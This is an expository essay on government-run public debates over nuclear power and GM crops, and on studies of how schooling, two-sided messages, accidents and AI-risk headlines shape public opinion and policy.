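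## Public debates organised by governments

An obvious remedy for the one-sided lessons Honig complained about is to let the other side speak too. Several European governments tried this nationally, paying for meetings where opponents of a technology could answer its supporters. Such exercises are rare. *Comparative cross-country analysis on preliminary identification of key factors underlying public perception* (Konrad, Espluga and colleagues, 2016) looked at how seven countries dealt with the public over nuclear power. It distinguished communication, in which a sponsor informs the public, from consultation, in which the sponsor collects the public's views, and participation, in which the two sides talk and either may change its mind. Every country had plenty of communication, but the team found only a handful of consultations and a single case of participation.

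### Austria debates a finished reactor

Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, in 1972. Florian Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* (2014) cites research showing that in the early 1970s more than half of the people in the region favoured the plant and over 30% were indifferent. Protest grew instead around the site of a planned second plant near Linz. In April 1976 the government decided to hold public debates in ten cities, where experts for and against nuclear power would take questions from the audience. Unlike the Home Office with *Protect and Survive*, it was willing to appear alongside its critics. According to Christian Forstner's chapter in Kirchhof's *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe* (2020), the government hoped to avoid confrontations like those in West Germany, where demonstrators had occupied a reactor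 site for nine months.

Bayer describes the plan as a case of the deficit model. The organisers expected an undecided audience whose doubts the experts could settle, but almost everyone who came was an opponent. In their notes, staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based United Nations body that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, described the Salzburg debate in December 1976 as a "festival for professional demonstrators", with chanting and ovations for two scientists who opposed the plant. About 1,000 people came to the Vienna debate the next month, some 90% of them opponents. The opponents elected their own chairman and read out demands, and the official organisers wondered whether to continue. The IAEA was hardly neutral, and some of the other debates were calmer, but Forstner and Bayer both consider the campaign a failure.

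The format suited the opponents. Members of the public, some of them young women, contradicted professors in front of reporters from across the country. They called the experts nuclear lobbyists, and the argument moved from the reactor to who had the right to decide about it. Engineers can answer questions about cooling pipes, but their training gives them no special authority on who should decide.

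The opponents united in May 1976, five months before the first debate, when conservationists, left-wing students and others formed a national umbrella group. Forstner thinks the announcement of the debates prompted them to do so. Corinna Prenner (2017) interviewed former activists for *Ein Zusammenspiel von Heterogenität und Homogenität* and traces their unity to a brochure the groups wrote that year, which set out the little they all agreed on. The debates, which the government paid for, then gave the new organisation repeated chances to gather its supporters and get into the newspapers.

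The government probably lost more trust through what it did afterwards. It sent parliament a report on nuclear energy as a summary of what the campaign had brought to light. In Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, activists complain that the report was extremely pro-nuclear and left out important facts that had come up in the debates. They took this as proof that the government had meant to deceive the public all along. Their account is partisan, but Chancellor Bruno Kreisky did little to correct the impression. When demonstrators asked to speak to him in October 1977, he compared their methods to those of terrorists and said he would not let "a few brats" treat him like that.

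### Why Austrians voted No

In the summer of 1978 the conservative People's Party, which had supported nuclear power for years, announced that the safety of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was still in doubt. Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the national museum of contemporary history, describes the party as turning anti-nuclear overnight. Kreisky called a referendum because his Social Democrats, who had enough seats to open the plant by themselves, did not want sole responsibility for it. On 5 November, 50.47% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Polls had predicted a clear Yes.

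The margin was so small that any of several influences could have decided the result. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky told reporters he could not say for certain that he would stay in office if he lost. Bayer thinks Kreisky wanted to rally his own supporters. But the remark also gave conservatives who supported nuclear power a reason to vote No, and Forstner thinks some of them probably did.

Only 64.1% of the electorate voted, compared with more than 91% in the parliamentary elections of the 1970s. Forstner concludes that the Social Democrats failed to get their supporters to the polls. But Bayer cites a 1979 analysis of local results, which found that many people stayed at home in places where the People's Party was strong. The party's leaders had told supporters to follow their conscience, and Bayer thinks those who favoured nuclear power saw no reason to vote. Local results can't show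 which individuals abstained, but they are better evidence than the national turnout, which doesn't separate the parties' supporters.

The western state of Vorarlberg voted 84.4% No, and No won there by more votes than it did nationally. People there had been marching since the early 1970s against a planned Swiss reactor just across the border, with the support of the main local newspaper. They had also defied Vienna before, in 1964, when some 20,000 of them stopped a minister from naming a ship on Lake Constance after a Social Democratic president. So without a group of voters who had made up their minds before the debates began, Zwentendorf would have opened.

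The debates may still have mattered elsewhere, since they helped to turn an uncontroversial power station into a national dispute. Neither Forstner nor Bayer tests the debates' effect by comparing the vote in the ten cities with the vote in similar towns that had no debate. The No vote also did not reflect a settled conviction. Parliament banned nuclear power within weeks, and Kreisky won a record victory the next spring, but over the following years public opinion moved clearly towards opening the plant, until the Chernobyl accident of 1986 ended the argument.

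### Advice from the losing side

Eighteen days after the referendum, the IAEA invited 21 people, mostly from other European countries, to discuss what had gone wrong. They agreed that organisers should limit audiences to 50 people, keep talks short, and leave plenty of time for discussion, including informal conversation. Speakers should answer questions in detail and mention the risks of nuclear energy at the start, so that nobody could force them to admit to "minor problems" later. They should not compare the risk of a reactor with that of skiing for an hour or drinking half a bottle of wine. The industry should send people who knew about energy in general, because audiences lost confidence in specialists who could not answer simple questions outside their field.

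Most of this advice is sensible. The skiing comparison, for example, fails for the reasons Slovic found: a skier chooses the risk, can stop at any time and endangers few other people. But the advice came from people who wanted nuclear power to succeed, and nobody had tested it. It was also mostly about how to speak, and a speaker who followed all of it in Salzburg would still have been defending a nearly finished reactor to people who wanted a say in whether to have one.

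The agency's plans soon moved away from the advice and back to what Konrad and colleagues call communication. Its new "public acceptance" programme, with a budget of $87,155, included a publication on "fairy tales and facts", more rebuttals of critics and training for secondary school teachers.

### Denmark and Sweden pay for discussion

Denmark debated nuclear power before it had ordered a reactor. In 1973 the electricity company Elsam submitted plans for nuclear power stations. A new organisation called OOA asked for time to discuss them, and the government agreed. In 1974 the Ministry of Commerce set up an energy information committee, run by an engineer who taught at a folk high school (Meyer, 2019, *Denmark Short Country Report*). These schools, which offer adult education without exams, had existed in Denmark since the nineteenth century, and people of all parties respected them.

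The committee gave grants to groups that wanted to hold a meeting, start a study circle or invite a foreign expert, rather than organising a series of big debates. It also supplied lists of speakers, films and reading, and published six books on energy. For the book on nuclear power, a scientist from the state nuclear laboratory and a professor critical of the technology wrote the overview together, and unions, industry and the electricity companies contributed their own views.

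By the organisers' count, all this reached 150,000 people, about 3% of the population. They never formally evaluated it, not even with a simple before-and-after survey like the one at the Harvard event on AI extinction. Meyer thinks the discussions probably gave people a fuller understanding of nuclear power and weakened their simple trust in its benefits. Opposition grew in the polls during these years, and in 1976 the government postponed its decision again. Parliament ruled out nuclear power in 1985.

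The committee lost its funding after two years. Members of the Conservative People's Party complained that the state was paying for anti-nuclear activism, and they were partly right. OOA's local groups applied for a lot of the money, and Meyer believes it helped them to grow. Anyone could apply, but companies and laboratories have fewer volunteers who want to run a weekend seminar. A pro-nuclear association did not appear until 1976, and two years later it had only 1,100 members. The Social Democrats, then in power, defended the committee in parliament but let it close.

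Still, the exercise did little visible damage to the government, which had kept its promise to allow time for discussion and had no finished power station to write off. Some of the study groups later looked for other sources of energy and contributed to the Danish wind turbines of the late 1970s.

In 1974, Sweden's Social Democratic government paid existing adult education associations linked to political parties, trade unions and churches to run study circles on energy for about 80,000 people. The government was planning a large nuclear programme and hoped for informed support. Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak, who studied the Swedish, Dutch and Austrian debates at the time, reported that the circles left many participants more uncertain.

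Other things were unsettling Swedes too. In Kirchhof's volume, Arne Kaijser credits the change in opinion mainly to Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel prizewinner in physics who turned against nuclear power after sitting on the board of the state nuclear company. Alfvén convinced the leader of the Centre Party, who campaigned against nuclear power and became prime minister in 1976.

Sweden's parliament wrote the question for the country's 1980 referendum on nuclear power. Opponents had expected a choice between closing the reactors and expanding the programme. Instead, two of the three options were almost identical, and both promised to close the reactors eventually but allowed six more first. These won 39.1% and 18.9% of the vote, while the third option, closing the existing reactors within ten years, won 38.7%. Sweden then doubled the number of its reactors to twelve. Ten were still running in 2010,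 the year by which parliament had promised to close them all.

### The Dutch exception

The Dutch energy debate is the best evidence that a government can hold a debate without turning people against the technology. In 1980 the Dutch government put off all decisions on new reactors and appointed a politically mixed committee to organise a national discussion of energy policy. The committee collected information from all the main interests and held about 3,000 local meetings between 1981 and 1984.

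Mulder (2012), in *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power*, used 30 opinion polls to trace what Dutch people thought of building more reactors. The share with no opinion fell from about half in 1975 to about 10% in 1980, and most of those who had made up their minds had turned against new reactors. Opposition peaked in 1981 and then fell steadily, and by early 1986 opponents were no longer a majority. Some people had become supporters, but the share who said they didn't know had grown more.

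Mulder credits the discussion with the change in Dutch opinion. He classified 50 years of Dutch television coverage and found that from 1976 programmes about nuclear power dealt mostly with how the country should decide and how much influence citizens should have. He argues that if these questions were what bothered people, 3,000 meetings could restore some trust regardless of what anyone said at them. Opinion moved less in West Germany, and in the United States support for nuclear power fell from about 50% to 35% over the same period.

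Mulder's argument rests on timing, but other events from the same period could also explain the fall in opposition. The fall began when the discussion was only just starting. A blockade of a Dutch reactor had ended in a fight with the police in 1981, which may have put people off the protesters. Unemployment was rising, and many activists had moved on to the campaign against American cruise missiles. Mulder finds neither unemployment nor the missile campaign convincing as a full explanation, but no poll compared people who attended the meetings with people who did not.

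The committee reported in 1984 that public support for more reactors was too low. Officials played this down, and in early 1986 the government asked parliament to approve new ones anyway. The Chernobyl accident followed almost immediately and support collapsed, so nobody can tell how ignoring the committee would otherwise have affected public trust.

### GM Nation?

Britain's debate about genetically modified crops produced better data than any of the nuclear debates. In 2003, when no farmer in Britain was growing the crops commercially, the government paid for GM Nation?, a six-week national debate on whether to allow it, run by an independent board. People held more than 600 public meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. Of those who replied, 86% disliked the idea of eating genetically modified food, and 54% never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

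The board knew that campaigners would fill the open meetings, so it also recruited 77 people who had taken no active part in the dispute. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading and talking about the subject, and met again. At first they were less hostile than people at the open meetings, and often unsure. By the second meeting, fewer were unsure and more were worried about the risks, although they also saw more possible benefits for medicine and poor countries. The board concluded that people became more sceptical as they learned more. This conclusion is reasonable but far from certain, because the sample was small and the board had no similar group that did not take part.

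Tom Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who carried out the official evaluation, had a polling company interview a representative sample of 1,363 people. Of these, 36% opposed genetically modified food, 13% supported it and 39% were neutral. Opposition was therefore more common than support, as in the questionnaires, but much weaker than the questionnaires had suggested.

Opponents can dominate public meetings even when they are a minority of the public, because they are more likely to attend. In a county of 100,000 adults with the survey's mix of opinion, 36,000 are opponents and 64,000 are not. If one opponent in 100 goes to a meeting, but only one in 1,000 of the others does, the meetings attract 360 opponents and 64 other people, so 85% of the audience is opposed. This can happen without anyone recruiting opponents to attend or acting in bad faith. The same process may explain much of what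 the IAEA's observers saw in Vienna and attributed to professional demonstrators.

The evaluators also thought the board had too little time and money. Most of the public never heard about the debate, which ended before the government published its own review of the science. In March 2004 ministers approved one type of modified maize, with conditions, and said they would judge other crops case by case. The company that developed the maize withdrew it within weeks, so the decision satisfied neither side.

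### What a debate changes

Researchers know least about what people learned, because hardly anyone tested them. But the settings suggest that learning varied widely. Members of a Danish study circle had a balanced book and several evenings to discuss it, while visitors to the Vienna debate mostly heard slogans.

The British groups became surer of their views, but the number of undecided people grew in the Netherlands, and many people in the Swedish circles became less certain. A possible explanation is that people with no opinion find reasons to form one, while people who have already taken a side hear something that makes them doubt it. This fits Britain and the Netherlands better than Sweden, where hardly anyone had criticised nuclear power before 1972 and few people can have held firm views by 1974. Where experts disagree, a rise in uncertainty may mean that people understand the subject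 better, though sponsors often count it as failure.

Debates helped opponents to organise, because meetings needed volunteers and critics had more of them, but this effect did not last. Bayer writes that the Austrian movement ended after it won because it had nothing left to campaign for, and Kaijser reports that most Swedish activists gave up after losing their referendum.

Trust depended on what the government did with the results of the debate. Suppose a citizen thinks it equally likely that the government is listening and that it has already decided. A government that is listening would omit the critics' best points from its final report perhaps 10% of the time, and one that has already decided would omit them 80% of the time. If the report omits them, the probability that the government was listening falls from 50% to about 11%. Without the debate there would have been no report, and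 she might have kept giving the government the benefit of the doubt.

A government that has already committed to a project usually loses by holding a public debate about it. If the debate goes well, the government gains little, because critics will say the result was fixed. If it goes badly, the government has to give up the project or ignore the people it invited. Austria was in this position in 1976. It had spent years building a reactor that eventually cost 14 billion schillings, so changing its mind would have meant a large financial loss, and everyone at the debates knew this. Denmark, by contrast, could give up its nuclear plans cheaply.

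France seems to contradict this. Its government gave opponents no effective way to influence policy, and its nuclear programme went ahead on schedule. Writing in Resources, Nelkin reports French polls taken after the Three Mile Island accident. More than 75% of people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the authorities would not tell them the truth. Yet 45% wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37% did not. A government that cares only about building reactors may do better without a debate, as long as it can tolerate that much distrust. Nelkin also thought that what each country built depended more on political institutions, such as courts and referendums, than on the strength of protest.

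### Experiments with two-sided messages

A two-sided message states the opposing case and either answers it or leaves it open. Carl Hovland and colleagues tested such messages on American soldiers in 1945, when the army worried that its men expected Japan to surrender quickly. Some heard a radio programme arguing that the war would last at least two more years. Others heard the same arguments plus a few for a short war. The two programmes were equally persuasive on average, but they persuaded different people. The table shows the net share of men who came to expect a longer war.

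| Soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Already expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |

The two-sided programme did better with sceptics and with educated listeners. It might have done better still if it had included one of the best arguments for a short war, that the Soviet Union might join in. Some of the men noticed the omission, and they minded it more in the programme that claimed to cover both sides. The Austrian report to parliament had the same weakness.

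Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis then tested how listeners respond when they hear the other side later. In 1949 they played American high school students a programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. The one-sided and two-sided versions were about equally persuasive. A week later some of the students heard a programme arguing the opposite. The net effect fell from 64% to 2% among those who had first heard the one-sided version, but only from 69% to 61% among those who had heard both sides. By 1954 the Soviet Union had roughly 150 nuclear weapons, so the two-sided version had given students a lasting belief in a poor forecast.

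Later reviews of many such experiments, by Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999, found that messages answering the opposing case were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones.

In 2017, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested a climate message in a study of 2,167 Americans. They told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised their estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. The gain disappeared among participants who also saw a misleading petition that denied the agreement. Those who read a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition before seeing it kept about 13 points of the gain.

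A teacher can use this approach for AI claims that have a clear answer, such as whether criminals can clone a voice. Serious experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, so a teacher who "refuted" one side would mislead the class. Leaving the question open will probably persuade fewer pupils of anything. Pupils who have heard the best case for each side should still be harder to sway when they meet one of those cases later, although the experiments tested this only with messages that argued for a conclusion.

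## What lasts: from school lesson to adult opinion and policy

Lumsdaine and Janis questioned their students again after a week, but school lessons about AI need to have an effect that lasts for years. A pupil taught at 12 cannot vote until 18, and few people write laws or run companies before middle age. A lesson that has worn off by then may still have taught a child to recognise a cloned voice, but it will have done little for public policy. The best evidence about lasting effects comes from natural experiments with school reforms.

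### Comparing neighbouring school years

Suppose two provinces bring in a new politics textbook in different years, and only for pupils who are just starting high school. Some years later, researchers ask the former pupils how much they trust the government, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are invented averages:

| Started high school in | Province A (new book from 2007) | Province B (new book from 2009) |
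|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 50 | 53 |
| 2007 | 56 | 55 |
| 2008 | 57 | 56 |
| 2009 | 58 | 61 |

Between the 2006 and 2007 intakes, trust rises by 6 points in province A, where the book changed, and by 2 points in province B, where it did not. Subtracting B's rise from A's, as in the Vermont labelling study, leaves 4 points attributable to the book change. In 2009 the book changes in B but not in A, and trust rises by 5 points in B and 1 point in A, which again leaves 4 points.

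Researchers look only at how each province changes, so it doesn't matter if people in B have always been more trusting. An earthquake or a scandal also matters little, because it affects pupils who started in 2006 about as much as those who started in 2007. But changes that arrive with the new books, such as better teachers, could still mislead researchers. The 2009 comparison could mislead them too, because pupils in A were already using the new book. If the book's effect in A was still growing as teachers got used to it, part of A's rise would be due to the book, and researchers would underestimate its effect in B.

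### Politics textbooks in China

*Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a real reform of this kind. Between 2004 and 2010, almost every Chinese province replaced its high school politics textbooks. The government said openly that it wanted to shape pupils' beliefs, and the new books gave more space to the rule of law, China's form of democracy and the faults of free markets. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones. In 2013 the team surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

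Students who had used the new books trusted officials more than students who had used the old ones, and thought bribery was less common. They considered China more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and of free markets. Most of these differences were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, so about 54% to 58% of the students with new books were closer to the government's view than the average student with old ones. The two groups trusted banks, charities and foreign investors about equally, which suggests that the new books changed students' opinion of officials and did not just make them more trusting in general.

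The reform did not achieve everything the government wanted. The new books also told pupils to protect the environment and "consume green", but students became slightly less willing to put the environment first, though that difference could be due to chance. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, another of the government's priorities, or that the books said too little about it. Students with the new books were less likely to have bought shares or bonds, but no more active in politics.

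The students had left school at most four years earlier, so the study can't show whether the effects last into middle age. They attended one of China's most selective universities, and fewer than one in five of those invited took part. Some may have learned from the new books what it was acceptable to say without changing their minds, though the survey was confidential and many rated the police and local government poorly.

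### Evolution in American schools

Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, followed the effects of teaching evolution further into adult life. American states publish standards for public school science. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. Arold used a score from 0, for standards that left evolution out or treated it unscientifically, to 1, for very thorough coverage. The exact year of a reform depended largely on election dates and on when state education board members' terms ended, so it was unlikely to coincide with a change in local beliefs.

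In a national science test, pupils in their last year of school answered only 32% of the questions on evolution correctly. Going from a score of 0 to 1 raised the share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points but had no effect on pupils' knowledge of other scientific topics.

The effect on adults was much larger. In a survey of about 1,800 people who had started high school after 1990, 58% agreed that humans developed from earlier species of animals. Going from 0 to 1 raised this share by 33 points, though the sample was small for such a detailed comparison and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 55 points. Based on the 33-point estimate, a reform a third as large would raise the share by about 11 points. The effect on adults may be larger than the effect on test scores because the test was hard, while answering the survey question requires remembering only one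 thing.

The reforms did not make people less religious or change their politics. They had the most effect on people raised in mainline Protestant churches, who on average held moderate views on evolution. The effect seemed smaller among people raised as evangelicals or without a religion. Many of the evangelicals would have heard the opposite at home and in church, and many of those raised without a religion would have accepted evolution anyway. This fits Kahan's account of why people resist facts, since most mainline Protestants could accept evolution without leaving their group.

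Thorough coverage also affected career choices, raising the number of people working in life sciences by about 3.5 per 10,000, from an average of about 15. Career choices are more convincing evidence than questionnaire answers, which people may give to please a researcher.

The Chinese and American reforms changed compulsory courses that pupils took over months or years. Pupils in China had to know the material for the university entrance exam, and American states often test the material in their standards. A single assembly about AI has none of these advantages. The reforms also show that a curriculum can pass on a government's preferred opinions as well as scientific facts, so parents have good reason to ask who wrote it.

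### Does schooling change views on the climate?

Neither of those subjects is a dangerous technology. The long-term evidence on climate change is mostly about how many years people spent at school, not what they learned there.

Angrist, Winseck and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital and Climate Change*, used 41 reforms in 20 European countries that made children stay at school longer. The people these reforms affected were pupils in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, when few schools taught anything about climate change. In 2016, long after they had grown up, a European survey asked them about it. The team estimated the effect of one extra year of school on the share of people giving answers favourable to climate action:

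| Outcome | Effect of one extra year, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Thinks the climate is changing | +2.8 |
| Says they often try to save energy | +2.7 |
| Favours subsidies for renewable energy | +2.1 |
| Favours higher taxes on fossil fuels | −0.6 (could be zero) |
| Voted for a green party | +0.3 (could be zero) |

So people who had stayed at school longer were more likely to support a policy that gives money away, but not one that would raise their own bills. The 2023 version of *Human Capital and Climate Change*, which covered 16 countries, reported that a year of school raised green voting by 35%. The 2024 version reduced that estimate to 4.3%, with a margin of error much larger than the effect. It also reported clear increases in about half the countries, but looking at many countries separately makes it easier to find a few large effects by chance.

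Powdthavee (2020), in *The Causal Effect of Education on Climate Literacy and Pro-Environmental Behaviours*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about England, which raised its school leaving age from 15 to 16 in September 1972. The change applied to children born from September 1957 onwards, so Powdthavee compared people born shortly before that date with people born shortly after it. Among those born after it, the share who stayed at school past 15 was 28 percentage points higher. When a national survey questioned both groups between 2012 and 2014, the later-born agreed more strongly that human behaviour contributes to climate change, by 0.17 standard deviations. Since only 28% of them had stayed on because of the law, the effect on those people must have been larger:

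effect on those who stayed on = 0.17 ÷ 0.28 = about 0.6 standard deviations

But these people were not clearly more willing to pay for greener products, support the Green Party or change any of eleven habits, such as using public transport.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Angrist and colleagues' effect on behaviour comes to about 0.1 standard deviations. Powdthavee's English study had margins of error mostly around ±0.5, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. The belief result is uncertain too, because Powdthavee tested 25 outcomes, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

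Extra schooling may affect support for political remedies more generally. Haftel and Solodoch studied reforms that raised the school-leaving age in 21 countries and found that having to stay at school longer lastingly increased people's support for the United Nations and other international organisations. Such support matters for any danger governments would have to handle by treaty.

A 2020 study by Eugene Cordero and colleagues came closer to testing climate lessons themselves. They surveyed people who had taken an intensive year-long course on climate change at San José State University in California at least five years earlier. Most graduates said the course had influenced decisions such as what to eat or which car to buy. The researchers estimated that these decisions saved an average of 2.86 tons of carbon dioxide per person per year, which would be a remarkable result for any kind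 of teaching. But students had chosen the course, and those who still cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer the survey. The estimate also relied on graduates' own judgement of what the course had changed, so it may credit the course with choices they would have made anyway, such as buying an electric car. The researchers could not check this by comparing graduates with similar students who had been kept off the course by chance.

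### Fifty years of Swedish opinion on nuclear power

Adults also learn about a technology from the news, and reports of an accident can reach a whole country in a day. Sweden has the best record of what happens to public opinion afterwards, because researchers at the University of Gothenburg have asked people about nuclear power since the 1970s.

The first large change in Swedish opinion on nuclear power did not follow an accident. In December 1973, 61% of Swedes who had a view wanted more nuclear power. By January 1975, after a year of intense public argument and the government's study circles, 68% were against it, according to Holmberg and Hedberg in *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space*.

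The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made negative views 5 to 10 percentage points more common, but the effect was gone by September. Chernobyl, in April 1986, made them 10 to 20 points more common, and Holmberg and Hedberg say most of that increase disappeared within a year. Opposition seems to have fallen more slowly in the yearly survey that began after the accident, with 75% wanting to phase out nuclear power in 1986, 71% in 1987 and 66% in 1988. But the survey has no figure from before the accident, and the researchers changed the question after the first year.

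The table combines figures from Holmberg (2020), in *Swedish Opinion on Nuclear Power 1986*, and Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman (2025), in *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024*. The remaining respondents had no opinion or did not answer.

| Year | Phase out nuclear power | Keep using it | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 75% | 12% | Chernobyl accident |
| 1990 | 57% | 27% | |
| 2009 | 31% | 51% | |
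| 2010 | 39% | 44% | New wording of the question |
| 2011 | 44% | 35% | Fukushima accident |
| 2017 | 58% | 26% | |
| 2020 | 49% | 31% | |
| 2022 | 31% | 54% | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 2024 | 31% | 50% | |

Part of the change between 2009 and 2010 came from rewording the question. The old question offered the option of renewing worn-out reactors, and the new one offered replacing them with up to ten new reactors. In 2010 the researchers asked both versions, and 52% wanted to keep using nuclear power when asked the old question, compared with 44% when asked the new one. That 8-point gap is about as large as the fall in support after Fukushima, which was 6 points on the old question and 9 on the new one.

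Opinion did not recover after Fukushima as it had after the earlier accidents. Support kept falling until 2017, then rose sharply between 2020 and 2022. The rise coincided with a steep increase in European electricity prices in 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. An effect of these events would fit Rankin's American surveys from the 1970s, in which people's views depended almost as much on whether they thought the country needed nuclear power as on whether they thought it was safe. But parties on the right also campaigned for new reactors in Sweden's September 2022 election. Among supporters of the conservative Moderate Party, the share who wanted to keep using nuclear power rose from 45% in 2020 to 80% in 2022, while among Green supporters it fell from 18% to 12%. The surveys cannot separate the effects of prices, war and campaigning.

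Party leaders have moved Swedish opinion on nuclear power further than any accident has. During the 1976 election campaign, the Conservatives and Liberals favoured nuclear power but said little about it. After the election they argued for it strongly, and within half a year opposition fell from 58% to 31% among Conservative supporters and from 64% to 35% among Liberal ones. Some opponents may have left those parties instead of changing their minds. But before the 1980 referendum, about four in five people who changed sides moved to the position of the party they already preferred.

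### When an accident meets a lesson

What people learned earlier should affect how they react to an accident, and there are at least three ways this could happen.

An accident can remind people of what they learned at school. A woman who was taught how a reactor can overheat may not think about it for twenty years. When a reactor fails, she remembers the lesson, and it affects her opinion of nuclear power for a few months, until news coverage fades and she stops thinking about it. If many people reacted this way, public opinion would shift and then shift back quickly, much as it did in Sweden in 1979.

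An accident can also confirm what someone was taught. A man whose teacher told him that serious accidents were rare but possible has no reason to change his mind after one happens. He may also trust that teacher's other warnings more. In a poll, he would look like someone who had ignored the accident, because neither of them would have changed his answer.

People who were taught something false, like the Japanese pupils who read in their schoolbooks that reactors could withstand a large tsunami, may have to abandon that belief entirely. A teacher who promises that something cannot happen takes a greater risk than one who says it is unlikely, because a single event can disprove the promise.

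These explanations are plausible, but the Swedish surveys can't test them because the published results don't separate people by what they learned about nuclear power at school. Researchers could test them by combining the two kinds of study. If a state added lessons on AI risk in 2027, they could compare the last pupils who missed the lessons with the first who took them, before and after the next serious AI incident. They would need to start soon to survey both groups before the incident.

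### From opinion to law

Swedish nuclear law has often changed independently of public opinion. When the Centre Party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976, most voters with an opinion shared his opposition to nuclear power. But his coalition partners did not, and he broke a campaign promise by letting a new reactor start up. The coalition broke apart over the issue two years later.

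In Sweden, Three Mile Island had a more lasting effect on policy than on opinion. A few days after the accident, the Social Democrats accepted their opponents' old demand for a referendum. The rise in opposition to nuclear power that followed the accident had disappeared by September, but the promise of a referendum remained. The vote led parliament to set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. But by 2009 more Swedes wanted to keep nuclear power than to give it up, and in 2010 parliament voted narrowly to let companies replace old reactors. Opinion then turned against nuclear power again, but parliament did not restore the ban. The reactors' owners closed four of them between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were no longer profitable.

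Politicians can safely ignore a majority if few people in it vote on the issue. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters want a strict law and 300 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote because of the law, a party that passes it gains at most 14 votes. If 10% of the opponents would change theirs, it loses 30. A lesson that creates another 50 mild supporters would hardly affect this result, but one that makes 20 existing supporters care enough to change their vote would reverse it. Polls that measure only approval can't distinguish mild supporters from those who would change their vote. Holmberg and Hedberg consider nuclear power one of the crucial reasons the Social Democrats lost power in 1976, which may be why the party gave way so quickly in 1979.

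Expected costs also affect opinion. Support for closing Sweden's reactors weakened in the late 1980s as the first closures approached and people began to expect higher electricity prices. Holmberg and Hedberg remark that people find it easier to take a side when the consequences are far off. Angrist and colleagues found a similar reluctance to pay in their results on subsidies and taxes.

Public concern can change the law quickly when political conditions favor it, as happened in Germany after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's reactors, overriding an earlier plan to close them. Days after the accident, it shut down the oldest reactors. Two weeks after the accident, the Green Party won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold, to lead the state's government for the first time. That summer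 parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a party that could take votes from the government, and a recent closure plan to return to. Swedish support for nuclear power also fell after Fukushima, but Sweden did not change its law.

The American campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze had plenty of public support but no such opening. In November 1982, eight of the nine states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. But the votes were only advisory, and President Reagan opposed the idea. He won re-election in 49 states in 1984, so many of the people who wanted a freeze must have voted for him.

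School lessons are a slow way to influence any of this. A 12-year-old who learns about AI risk in 2026 will first vote in a national election in 2032 or later. If a serious incident leads governments to write new laws before then, those governments will be answering to today's adults. Lessons can help the next generation of voters understand such an incident, but campaigners who want laws within the next few years will have to persuade people who are already adults.

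## What experiments with AI risk messages have found

Researchers have tested warnings about AI almost entirely on adults, so their results are more useful to campaigners who want new laws than to schools. The findings seem to contradict each other. Some researchers report that warnings about extinction make people more worried about AI, while others report that extinction is the topic least likely to prompt people to act.

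### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

Researchers who study bias and other present harms of AI have often complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three trials run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI causing a catastrophe. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a comparison group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

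The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first trial and 0.25 in the third. Answers on such scales usually have a standard deviation of about one point, so the effect is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the average that Tannenbaum's team found for fear appeals. When participants in the third trial answered on a ten-point scale instead, the rise was 0.31 points, which chance could explain once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing (they had registered 69 in advance).

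Reading about catastrophe did not clearly reduce people's worry about present harms. In the first trial, people who did so rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of significance after correction. In the larger third trial, they rated it 0.11 points higher, and the margin of error makes a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

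These ratings are a lenient test of whether warnings about extinction distract from other AI risks. Participants can rate every danger highly, but newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so they must choose which dangers to address. The trials are good evidence that people who read headlines about extinction still care about biased hiring software, but they are not good evidence that editors and ministers still care about it.

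Participants also said that a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about as much impact as the present harms. Extinction would be worse than biased software, so many of them were probably considering how likely each outcome was, although the question asked them to assume it had happened.

### Longer warnings, and who responds to them

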